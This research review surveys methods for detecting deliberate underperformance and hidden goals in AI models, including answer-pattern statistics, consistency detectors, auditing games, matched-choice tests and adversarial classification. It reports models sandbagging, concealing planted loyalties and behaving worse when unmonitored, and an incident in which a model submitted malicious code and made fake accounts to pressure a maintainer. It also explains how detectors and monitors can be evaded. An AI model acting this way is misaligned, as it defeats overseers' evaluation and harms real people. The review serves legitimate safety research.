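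However, people are bad at imitating chance. When they try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch between them about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Orthey and colleagues asked 73 people to fake red–green color blindness over 100 trials and compared them with simulated guessers. The total score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance, while the number of switches gave 0.69. When a second version of the task varied how faint the colors looked, the switch count did no better than chance, but a test for whether correct answers depended on faintness had an AUC of 0.70.

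### A preference for certain letters

Language models told to do badly may also leave a pattern in their answers. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small models 2,000 questions, divided equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so chance was 10%. When told to underperform deliberately, none of the models scored significantly below chance in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

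Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction to do badly. They kept the same answer on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B did change its answers, but by favoring options in the middle of the list. It chose E for 31.8% of questions and F for 26.1%, and the content of those options apparently had little effect on its choices. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by about 33 percentage points after it was told to do badly.

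Cacioli also told the models to pick the answer they thought least likely to be correct. Qwen's accuracy then fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3.0%. These two models could avoid correct answers, but a general instruction to underperform did not make them do so. The logic of a below-chance test was sound, but the test would have missed all three models because of how they responded to that general instruction.

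In a follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli measured the preference for certain letters using normalized entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p / ln 10,

where p is the share of answers given to each of the ten letters. H is 1 if the model uses all ten equally, 0.30 if it divides its answers evenly between two letters, and 0 if it always picks the same one. For Llama, H fell from 0.972 under normal instructions to 0.681 when told to underperform, while accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. H barely changed for the other two models, which again mostly ignored the instruction.

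The first study kept the options in their original order, so the preference for E and F might have come from how the questions were written. In the follow-up, Cacioli moved each question's options a random number of places along the list. Llama still chose E about half the time. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

But the pattern was less clear for individual questions. Llama gave the same letter before and after the move only 37.3% of the time, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof that it was following position. The size of the effect also varied between studies: H had fallen only to 0.793 in the first, which used the same questions. Phi's apparent preference for J in the first study did not reappear.

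Cacioli warns that a more sophisticated model that chose its wrong answers by content would leave no such sign, so the test may be least useful on the most capable models. The false positive rate is also unknown. A model that truly doesn't know the answer may also favor one letter, and other kinds of stressful instructions might have the same effect as an instruction to underperform.

### Easy and hard questions

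A test-taker who is really struggling usually does better on easy questions than on hard ones. Orthey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people faking a cognitive impairment did worse than chance on easy items and moved toward chance as the items got harder. An evaluator can look for this reversal even when the total score seems normal.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a standard model from educational testing. The probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers a question correctly is

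P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Suppose θ is 0 and a is 1. The test-taker has an 88% chance on an easy question with b = −2 and a 12% chance on a hard one with b = 2. Passing the easy question and failing the hard one then has a probability of about 78%, while the reverse has a probability of 1.4%. Both give a score of one out of two. A person-fit statistic adds up this sort of evidence over the whole test and flags patterns that are too improbable for the test-taker's estimated ability.

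Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of up to 192 language models. They then told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the models changed their behavior only on one category of question or only after a trigger phrase, person-fit statistics caught at least 80% of cases at a false positive rate of 10%. At those rates, if 1% of models were sandbagging, only about 7% of the flagged models would be sandbagging.

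These were safety questions, and a "correct" answer generally meant refusing a harmful request. The models were hiding their usual willingness to comply, so the result may not apply to models that hide skill at hacking or biology. Person-fit can also miss models that change their behavior on every question, because the whole answer pattern can shift to that of a different but plausible test-taker. To catch those models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compare the result of a 40-question test with an earlier estimate of the same model's ability. That estimate must come from a test on which the model was not sandbagging.

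### Asking the same question in different ways

In *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026), Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues introduce Cross-Context Consistency, or C³, a detector that measures how much a model's answers differ across several paraphrases of one question. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and C³ averages the cosine distances between these vectors. This distance is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge.

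C³ relies on the idea that real ignorance is stable. A model that doesn't understand a topic should get things wrong in much the same way each time, whereas a model that is pretending has to choose how to look weak each time, and its choices may not match. C³ needs no examples of sandbagging and no access to the model's internals, but it would be weak against a model that sandbags consistently.

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (2026), by the same researchers, compares C³ with classifiers trained on embeddings of honest and deceptive text to recognize sandbagging. These lie detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model, because they had learned to recognize which model was writing. C³ caught 67% of cases at a false positive rate of 5%. This is much better evidence of a real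 signal, though Lin and colleagues still consider the problem open.

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) use a separate method with almost the same name, "Cross-Contextual Consistency" (C3), to estimate whether an answer is credible. They place an irrelevant sentence before a question and check whether the model's answers change. C3 was not designed to detect sandbagging, but the results bear on Lin and colleagues' assumption. Across 16 models, less stable answers were more likely to be wrong. Stability distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.917 on arithmetic word problems, but only 0.597 on high school statistics.

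Models that honestly don't know the answer can therefore give unstable answers too. The two studies are compatible, because they vary the question in different ways and a sandbagging model's answers could be even less stable. But an evaluator who compared a suspected sandbagger with a strong, honest model might mistake ordinary ignorance for sandbagging. A fairer comparison would be with honest models that score about the same.

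Evaluators can also vary the context by making one version of a question look less like a test. *Playing dumb* proposes asking about dangerous biology once in the formal style of an evaluation and once in a casual style. A model that sandbags only when it recognizes a test should do better on the casual version, unless it recognizes that version as part of the test too.

### Looking at scores in order

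The order of a model's scores might also reveal a strategy. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a mathematical model. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. Here the rewards are scores on a 50-round test of dangerous abilities, and the agent has five actions with average scores from 2.4 to 78.4. If its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise they release it, and it can act freely for more rounds.

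An agent optimizing for high scores over its lifetime does best by holding back during the test. With a limit of 1,000 points, its optimal plan is to take the most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten rounds and then mix in safer ones. Dyer and colleagues represent an incompetent agent as one that always takes the safest action, and it would score close to zero throughout.

The detector applies a likelihood ratio test of these two explanations to the whole score sequence. The most dangerous action produces the top score of 90 in 75% of rounds, and the safest does so in 1%. If the optimal plan calls for the most dangerous action in the first round, a score of 90 in that round is 75 times as likely from a sandbagger as from an incompetent agent. Two such scores in the first two rounds would give a likelihood ratio of 5,625.

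In simulations, the test was almost perfect with a limit of 500 points, but almost useless with a limit of 100 points and 100 rounds of freedom after release. A strict limit forces the sandbagger to hold back almost from the beginning, so its record is nearly the same as an incompetent agent's. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the limit is or how long it might operate freely after release.

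These simulations used no language models. The detector also had the sandbagger's exact plan and an exact model of how an incompetent agent would behave. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent aware of this test might choose a different plan.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues ran their five-model exercise as a contest. A red team of three or four people prepared the models and tried to mislead a similarly sized blue team about which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. A model counted as a sandbagger if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on one of the tests when given its secret password.

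The game included benign models designed to attract suspicion, unlike an earlier blinded audit for hidden objectives. The blue team did not know which original models the five came from. It could not compare the five with one another, only with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weak model it knew to be honest.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours studying the models' outputs, changing their prompts and examining their internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Its estimated probability that each model was sandbagging changed as follows.

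| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. It wrongly flagged all three benign models and named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model that should be deployed. In the second phase, it was right about Cedar and Maple but changed its mind about Oak, so it got two out of five right. Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the first result does not prove that the methods were worse than guessing. The blue team probably also exaggerated its probabilities, because winning required assigning at least 90% to each sandbagger.

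The blue team had done much better in a practice game with simpler models. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and did not wrongly flag any of the three benign models. The sandbagger it caught had made obviously intentional mistakes.

### Comparing the methods

The blue team used people and AI agents to look for suspicious mistakes in the outputs. They found none in Cedar, which behaved like a genuinely weaker model, but they did find suspicious behavior in the benign models. One AI reviewer thought Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions was so close to 50% that the model might have chosen it to avoid attention. Yew was a copy of the honest reference model, disguised to look larger. The blue team expected more of a large model, so they took Yew's ordinary failures as evidence of sandbagging.

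Changing the system prompt was no more reliable. The blue team tried 16 prompts, including Bible verses, and expected sandbaggers' scores to rise more than benign models' scores. Oak's score on the hacking puzzles rose by 8 points, which led to the one correct verdict. But the benign models often improved as much, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

Internal probes did better on Cedar. A linear probe multiplies a network's internal values by learned weights and adds the results to give a score. The blue team trained probes to separate activity during honest and dishonest statements, and the probes' scores were clearly higher on Cedar across many tests. On Oak the probes failed, and harmless habits in some models set off false alarms. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional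 networks* (2026) likewise notes that probes' performance varies between models and that probes generalize poorly across kinds of deception.

Training on a single correct demonstration was the most effective method. For each test, the blue team took one solution by a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and measured the change in score. Cedar improved greatly on the tests where it had been sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking puzzles, but a later experiment raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

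Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, the minimum difference used to define a sandbagger, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The honest reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning questions. Most models scored almost perfectly at tic-tac-toe, because their opponent always played the same way and the demonstration contained a winning sequence of moves.

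| Method | Access needed | Cedar | Oak | Benign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying outputs | Outputs | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures | Frequent false alarms |
| Changing prompts | Inputs and outputs | Small gains | 8-point gain | Often similar gains |
| Deception probes | Internal activity | Clearly raised scores | Failed | Some false alarms |
| Training on one demonstration | Training | Large gains | About 35 points, after the game | Sometimes 10 points or more |

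Only the first two methods are possible in a black-box audit.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues also added random noise to the models' weights, a method from *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025). Noise can disrupt sandbagging more than the underlying ability, so the score may rise. With the best amount of noise, scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they performed well. In models that had only been told to sandbag, scores had typically doubled.

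### How far the game generalizes

The red team directly trained Cedar and Oak to underperform, which may have made them unusually hard to catch. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons would probably have to work out when and how to do it, and an evaluator might be able to read that reasoning. But Cedar and Oak's abilities may also have been unusually easy to restore, since a model with its own reasons to hide an ability might resist training meant to restore it.

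Both sandbaggers came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and only one blue team took part in the final game. All the tests had answers that the evaluators could check, unlike open-ended research. The red team also built its models before the blue team began, and a detector that does well against one fixed sandbagger can miss another. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) examines this problem.

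The distinction between sandbagging and benign models was less clear than the labels suggest. In a commentary, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and coauthor Joseph Bloom point out that a benign model may also score higher when someone changes its prompt, because nobody had found the best way to use it, a problem evaluators call under-elicitation. A password that unlocks a hidden ability raises a model's scores in the same way. Taylor and Bloom think they should have trained the benign models to their full ability before the game, or required the sandbaggers to show some understanding that they were underperforming.

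Real sandbagging may also be rare. In *White box control at UK AISI*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 no overt signs of sandbagging in its recent testing runs. But Cedar escaped notice easily, so this is weak evidence that subtle sandbagging was absent.

### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. A detector has to identify sandbagging models without flagging benign ones, while training only has to ensure that no model is still underperforming when the evaluators measure it. If the training also improves a benign model, the evaluators get a better estimate of what that model can do.

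Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test, and two models each score 40%. After training on a correct demonstration, one scores 70% and the other 48%. The developer now knows that the first model needs safeguards, whether it was sandbagging or just under-elicited. A detector would have had to distinguish sandbagging from under-elicitation, and the second model's 8-point gain might have looked suspicious as well.

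This requires the ability to train the model, which developers have but outside evaluators often lack. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also reports that those who have the weights can already bring out hidden abilities by training the model on demonstrations.

It also requires a correct demonstration of the right task. Training Cedar on one task usually improved its performance on others, but training Oak on tasks where it was not sandbagging did not improve its performance on the hacking puzzles. For open-ended research, it may be that nobody can write a correct demonstration. Evaluators could instead reward good results through reinforcement learning, but this fails if the model never produces one. A model might also perform well whenever it recognizes that it is in training and continue to sandbag elsewhere.

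Taylor and colleagues want better detectors even where removal works, because a model that deliberately hides its abilities is a more serious problem than one that needed a better prompt. Comparing the trained model's scores with those of an untrained copy would show how much the training had changed, but not why.

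## Can decision patterns expose a hidden goal?

A test of ability has right answers, so an evaluator can look for wrong ones that seem deliberate. But many of an agent's decisions have several acceptable answers. A purchasing agent that secretly serves one of two good suppliers makes no visible mistake when it picks that supplier. An observer may still detect the preference by posing the same decision many times and changing only who benefits.

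### Changing only who benefits

Suppose a company suspects that its purchasing agent favors a supplier called Northgate. The company writes two bids, one cheaper and one with faster delivery, and repeatedly asks the agent to choose. In half of the trials, the cheaper bid comes from Northgate and the faster one from a rival. In the other half, the company swaps the names and changes nothing else. If the agent picks the cheaper bid 70% of the time when it is Northgate's and 50% of the time when it is the rival's, swapping the names has changed the rate by 20 percentage points.

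This is a matched-choice test. The company doesn't need to know how an uncontrolled agent would weigh price against speed, because the agent faces the same trade-off in both halves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) checks explanations of a model's behavior with similar experiments, changing one detail and comparing the answers.

But the company has to guess the right name. A test of Northgate won't reveal a loyalty to another supplier, or a loyalty that appears only in contracts above a million dollars. Researchers have trained models to have a hidden goal and asked auditors to find it, to learn how hard such guessing is.

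### An objective that three of four teams found

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists some of these beliefs, including that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate, and that they penalize a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. The model learned to exploit these supposed biases and to hide that it was exploiting them.

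*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams who did not know the objective then examined the model, and three found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. One team's failure doesn't prove that the data were essential, but the model's outputs revealed little about the objective. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that the beliefs are fictional, so an outside reviewer cannot recognize them from outputs alone. A reader might notice an odd recipe, but would have no reason to connect it with an answer about Kotlin.

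An auditor can easily check whether an altered model favors chocolate in recipes, but thinking to check for chocolate is difficult. To check, the auditor can ask the altered model and its original for the same 100 recipes and count how many of each model's recipes contain chocolate.

AI auditors had the same trouble. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

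An auditor who can see token probabilities can find clues to a hidden goal more quickly. *Diff Mining* compares how strongly the altered model and a reference model favor each possible next token, then lists the tokens with the largest differences. The list for the Marks model included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI". Such a list doesn't establish the model's goal, but the auditor can use it to decide what to test.

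### Audits of many models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it had learned not to confess. One behavior was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best of the 12 additional tools, it succeeded in 58.0%. That tool used a second AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, and averaged 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

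Other tools can suggest which choices to compare in a matched-choice test. In one case, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigating agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies and identified the behavior in 29 of 32 runs.

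Evidence alone was often not enough to identify the behavior. Some agents read a direct description of a model growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with finding the right one among many possibilities.

These success rates don't measure how well the agent would separate controlled models from innocent ones, because all 56 models had a planted behavior. The agent would presumably have submitted ten guesses about an innocent model too. It is also unclear how far the results apply to behaviors that nobody planted, as *Would this change your answer?* notes about auditing games in general.

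Auditors may also succeed partly because of what models write about their own reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited models with planted biases and measured how often each one openly used its bias in its reasoning. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the success of black-box audits. If a model kept the bias out of its reasoning, the auditor could study only its choices.

### A loyalty that few questions reach

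Lamerton and Roger worked with models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. In test conversations, the models encouraged extreme acts about 70% of the time when the user held extreme views that favored the chosen politician, and at most 1% of the time when the user favored a different politician.

The auditors had five levels of knowledge. At each level they tried five techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the beginning of its answer for it, and collected 30 completions per technique. The table combines the techniques, so each percentage is based on 150 completions.

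| What the auditor knew | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

With no detections in 150 attempts, the true rate could still be about 2%. The percentages count only completions that revealed the actual loyalty. Lamerton and Roger checked an AI judge's flags by hand and rejected about a third. Models often invent a secret loyalty when a question suggests they have one, so a confession is weak evidence unless its details are right.

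In ordinary conversations, the loyal models were nearly identical to the originals, with a KL divergence below 0.006 nats (natural-log units) per token. But evidence adds up over a long text. The divergence for the 7B model was 0.0043 nats per token, so by the earlier rule of 6.9/D, detecting the change with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 1,600 tokens. To do this well, an observer would need the exact token probabilities of both models, and the result would show that somebody had changed the model but not why.

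Monitoring the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were. When 12.5% of the data taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from that portion. At 3.125%, one of the three highest-rated conversations did. These samples are very small, but an investigator can learn the politician's name and see an example of the condition from even one correctly flagged conversation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get data past such a monitor.

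### How many trials the test takes

Lamerton and Roger also ran a matched-choice test on the 7B model. They gave the auditor the politician's name and the condition, then repeated the audit with the names of four other politicians. The loyal response appeared in 18% of completions for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others.

The number of trials needed to detect such a difference depends on the power the auditor wants and on the significance level, another name for the accepted false positive rate. If the two response rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials in each arm (each version of the question) is about

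n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

At a 5% significance level and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Distinguishing 18% from 6% then requires 2.80² × (0.148 + 0.056) / 0.12², or about 110 trials per arm.

Lamerton and Roger had 50 completions per arm, which gives a power of only about 47%. Their 18% represents nine completions, compared with two to four for each of the other four politicians. None of these individual comparisons reaches the 5% level in an exact test. Pooling the other four politicians gives a p-value of around 1%, so the loyalty probably did show in the completions, but the effect size is uncertain.

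An auditor who doesn't know the principal has to test many names. With 1,000 candidates and a 5% significance level, the test would wrongly flag about 50 innocent names. The standard correction divides that level by 1,000, which raises z₁ to 4.06 and the required sample to about 340 trials per arm for each candidate. Even if the candidates serve as one another's comparison, the audit needs about 340,000 trials.

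Screening can reduce the total number of trials. The auditor could run 50 trials for each name and keep only names with six or more loyal responses. This would retain the real principal about 91% of the time, along with about 78 innocent names. Running 340 more trials on each remaining name would bring the total to about 77,000.

These figures hold only if the auditor already knows the condition. If there are also 100 possible conditions, the auditor has to test 100,000 combinations. The correction raises the trials needed per combination only to about 490, but the total is 49 million. Lamerton and Roger also consider an exhaustive search impractical and suggest starting with the most plausible threats.

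Asking a better question reduces the number of trials needed far more than improving the statistical method does. In Lamerton and Roger's test conversations, which closely matched the condition, the 7B model gave the loyal response 69.5% of the time for the real principal and never in 100 conversations about other politicians. Fewer than ten trials per arm would usually be enough to detect a difference that large.

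### Innocent reasons for a biased choice

A matched-choice test can show that a name affects a decision, but the cause may be innocent. Northgate might really have a better record of on-time delivery, and the agent might know this from its training. The company could rule this out by using invented suppliers with no history, but then the test would leave out the supplier the agent might be loyal to.

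Training data can also create an unintended preference, for example because a well-known brand appears more often in favorable reviews. Prompt wording can affect the agent's choices too. If the prompt always lists Northgate first, an agent that tends to choose the first option will look loyal to Northgate, so the company should randomize the order.

A model with no hidden loyalty can give loyal-looking responses simply because it is careless. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, their smallest loyal model gave loyal-looking responses in 40% of 20 audits, compared with 70% for the original model of that size, which had no planted loyalty.

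The result also depends on which other politicians the auditor uses for comparison. One version of the 7B model was less selective than the others and gave the loyal response in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician, who may have resembled the chosen one, and in none of 11 about another. An auditor who compared the chosen politician only with very different ones would have mistaken a preference for a type of politician for loyalty to one person.

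Running the same test on a trusted original copy of the model helps with most of these problems. If the original favors Northgate by 10 points and the suspect model by 12, most of the preference was there already. The comparison requires more data, though. If the original gives the loyal response 6% of the time for every name, distinguishing 18% from 6% takes about 170 trials in each of four arms, or roughly 690 instead of the 220 needed without the original. The comparison also fails if the original has the same hidden loyalty.

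If the system being tested is an agent rather than a bare model, the preference could also come from its operator's instructions. Testing the model without its harness can help distinguish between these explanations.

### Is a consistent preference a goal?

A preference that passes these checks may still be a habit rather than a goal. A model with a goal should find different ways to reach the same result as its situation changes, while a habit may appear only in situations like those where the model learned it.

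By this standard, Lamerton and Roger's models had something closer to a habit than a goal. The three main models gave the loyal response about 70% of the time in the prepared test conversations, but only 40% to 50% of the time when Petri, given full knowledge of the loyalty, improvised the conversations. Three other versions gave it 55% to 65% of the time in the prepared conversations and only 3 times out of 60 with Petri. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that the behavior is especially narrow.

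The Marks model is more likely to have a goal. Its use of chocolate and its treatment of Kotlin both match its beliefs about reward models, and they have no other obvious connection. An auditor could test this explanation by telling the model about an invented preference of reward models and checking whether its answers change to match.

A model that recommends one vendor out of habit harms a customer who wants impartial advice as much as a model that aims to enrich that vendor does. But the difference matters for predicting what the model will do in new situations.

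Persistence does not show that a goal is secret, either. In *Investigating Alignment Failures in AISI's Incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a hacking test in July 2026. The model submitted malicious code and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

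AISI researchers then replayed the incident in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They kept the task the same and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still attacked in every sample, so asking a model about a decision is a poor substitute for observing what it does. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

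Mythos 5's mistakes also leaned in one direction. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues never saw a clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. They suspect that the model's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let it finish its openly assigned task.

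### Models that suspect a test

These methods all assume that a model makes the same choices in a test as in ordinary use. If it behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, those signs work like a trigger, and more trials that contain them won't reveal how the model behaves without them.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Of the newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Anthropic models also mentioned the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned it in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing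 the test.

A model can also look worse than it is if it suspects that its situation is fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could be hurt, but its attacks still broke the rules of the challenge.

One response is to make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work with. Its realism score, which measures how hard its conversations are to tell from real ones, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' cheating rate did not change significantly, so either suspicion had little effect on cheating in these tests or the models remained suspicious.

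*Propensities Please* instead uses a matched-choice test that varies only whether the model believes anyone is watching. In one experiment, the model Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant instructed to put sales above honesty only when it was confident that nobody would read the conversation. A customer asked whether there was anything to know before paying. Kimi hid the awkward cancellation terms in 3 of 100 conversations, and in 11 of 100 when a notice implied that monitoring was off. In its reasoning, Kimi often dismissed such notices as too convenient to be true.

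The researchers next trained Kimi on invented documents that made the notice credible. Kimi then hid the terms in 90 of 100 conversations with the notice and 14 of 100 without it. A matched-choice test would have needed about 155 trials per arm to detect the difference reliably before this training, and fewer than ten after it.

The training might have made Kimi more dishonest instead of revealing what it would already have done. The researchers checked for this with two versions of GPT OSS 120B. In conversations with the notice, a version that other researchers had trained to seek high scores behaved badly 9% of the time before training on the documents and 33% after. The original version, which the researchers didn't expect to hide anything, showed no such increase. They conclude that most of the effect came from the change in belief, though they can't fully rule out a change in the model's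 dispositions.

This method requires training the model, so a black-box audit can't use it. It also hasn't yet caught a model that hides its behavior without having been set up by researchers to do so. *Propensities Please* first looked for such a model among 13 open models and found none that reliably behaved well because it suspected oversight. The models either behaved well out of honesty or misbehaved even though they knew it was a test. A model whose behavior doesn't change after the extra training could still be hiding something, because it might not have believed the documents.

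## Which signals survive a controller who adapts?

A controller who learns which signals a detector uses can try to remove them. Some are easy to remove, but removing others would mean giving up what the controller wanted from the agent.

### Detection as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier scores each feature of a case by how much more common it is in malicious cases than in innocent ones, and flags the case if the total passes a threshold. The adversary can change features but loses something with each change. Its best strategy is to find the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the smallest loss, and to make them only if escaping detection is worth more than that loss. A spammer, for example, will not edit a message so heavily that it no longer sells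 the product.

Suppose a purchasing agent's record scores 5 points above the threshold, and escaping detection is worth 20 units to its controller. Changing when the agent acts would remove 3 points and lose the controller 1 unit. Changing how it writes would remove another 3 points and lose 2 units. Ending the agent's preference for one supplier would remove 5 points but lose 100 units. The controller changes the timing and the wording, and the agent goes on favoring the supplier. If the supplier choices alone were enough to flag the agent, the controller would lose more by escaping detection than it would gain. Weak evidence can therefore be more useful than strong evidence if the controller would lose more by removing it. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) also build their model around the tradeoff an attacker faces when adapting to a classifier, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial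 Classification*.

Dalvi and colleagues tested their approach on 2,893 emails, 481 of them spam. An ordinary classifier missed 94 of the spam messages. Once a simulated spammer could make up to 20 changes to each message, the classifier missed all 481. The researchers then gave the classifier a model of the spammer. For each message, it added up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that one. This version missed 93 and flagged no legitimate email, while the ordinary classifier had flagged two. When the spammer's changes had to roughly preserve each message's meaning, the ordinary classifier missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

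This recovery depended on the classifier having unusually good information about the spammer's options, costs and gains, and on the spammer not expecting it to adapt. When both sides kept adapting over many rounds, they never reached a stable outcome. Each time the classifier adjusted to the spammer's latest changes, the spammer switched to others, and the earlier changes started working again.

### How social bots adapted

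Operators of social bots have also adapted to detection, though more slowly. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) describes how decoy accounts caught thousands of bots in 2011, and how later bots copied the daily timing of real users. In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues checked which accounts Twitter had suspended in several groups of known bots.

| Accounts | Still active | Suspended |
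|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| Bots posting scam links | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Fake followers bought from vendors | 25.4% | 73.5% |
| Spambots from a 2009 collection | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| Bots promoting a politician | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| Bots promoting a phone app | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Bots promoting Amazon products | 99.6% | 0.0% |

Twitter suspended most of the crude bots but very few of those that imitated people well. Account age does not explain the difference, since the scam accounts were newer than most of the others. But survival is an imperfect measure of evasion, because Twitter may have noticed some accounts and left them alone.

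A marketing firm ran almost 1,000 political bots for a candidate for mayor of Rome. The accounts had detailed fake profiles and thousands of followers, and they posted a few harmless tweets a day. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted it within minutes. The firm could make each account look human, but the accounts had to promote the candidate to be useful. Even so, retweeting the candidate was not enough to identify a bot. The researchers checked the accounts that had done so and confirmed only half as bots.

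*Social Fingerprinting* (2017) concludes from such groups that bots with the same operator share a goal, so their histories resemble one another even when each looks normal alone. The paper also reports that a classifier built for evolving spammers failed on these bots because they had not evolved in the way its designers expected. The evidence for comparing groups is partly circular, because Cresci and colleagues labeled the bots by looking for similarities among accounts and would have missed any that did not behave alike.

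### What makes a signal last

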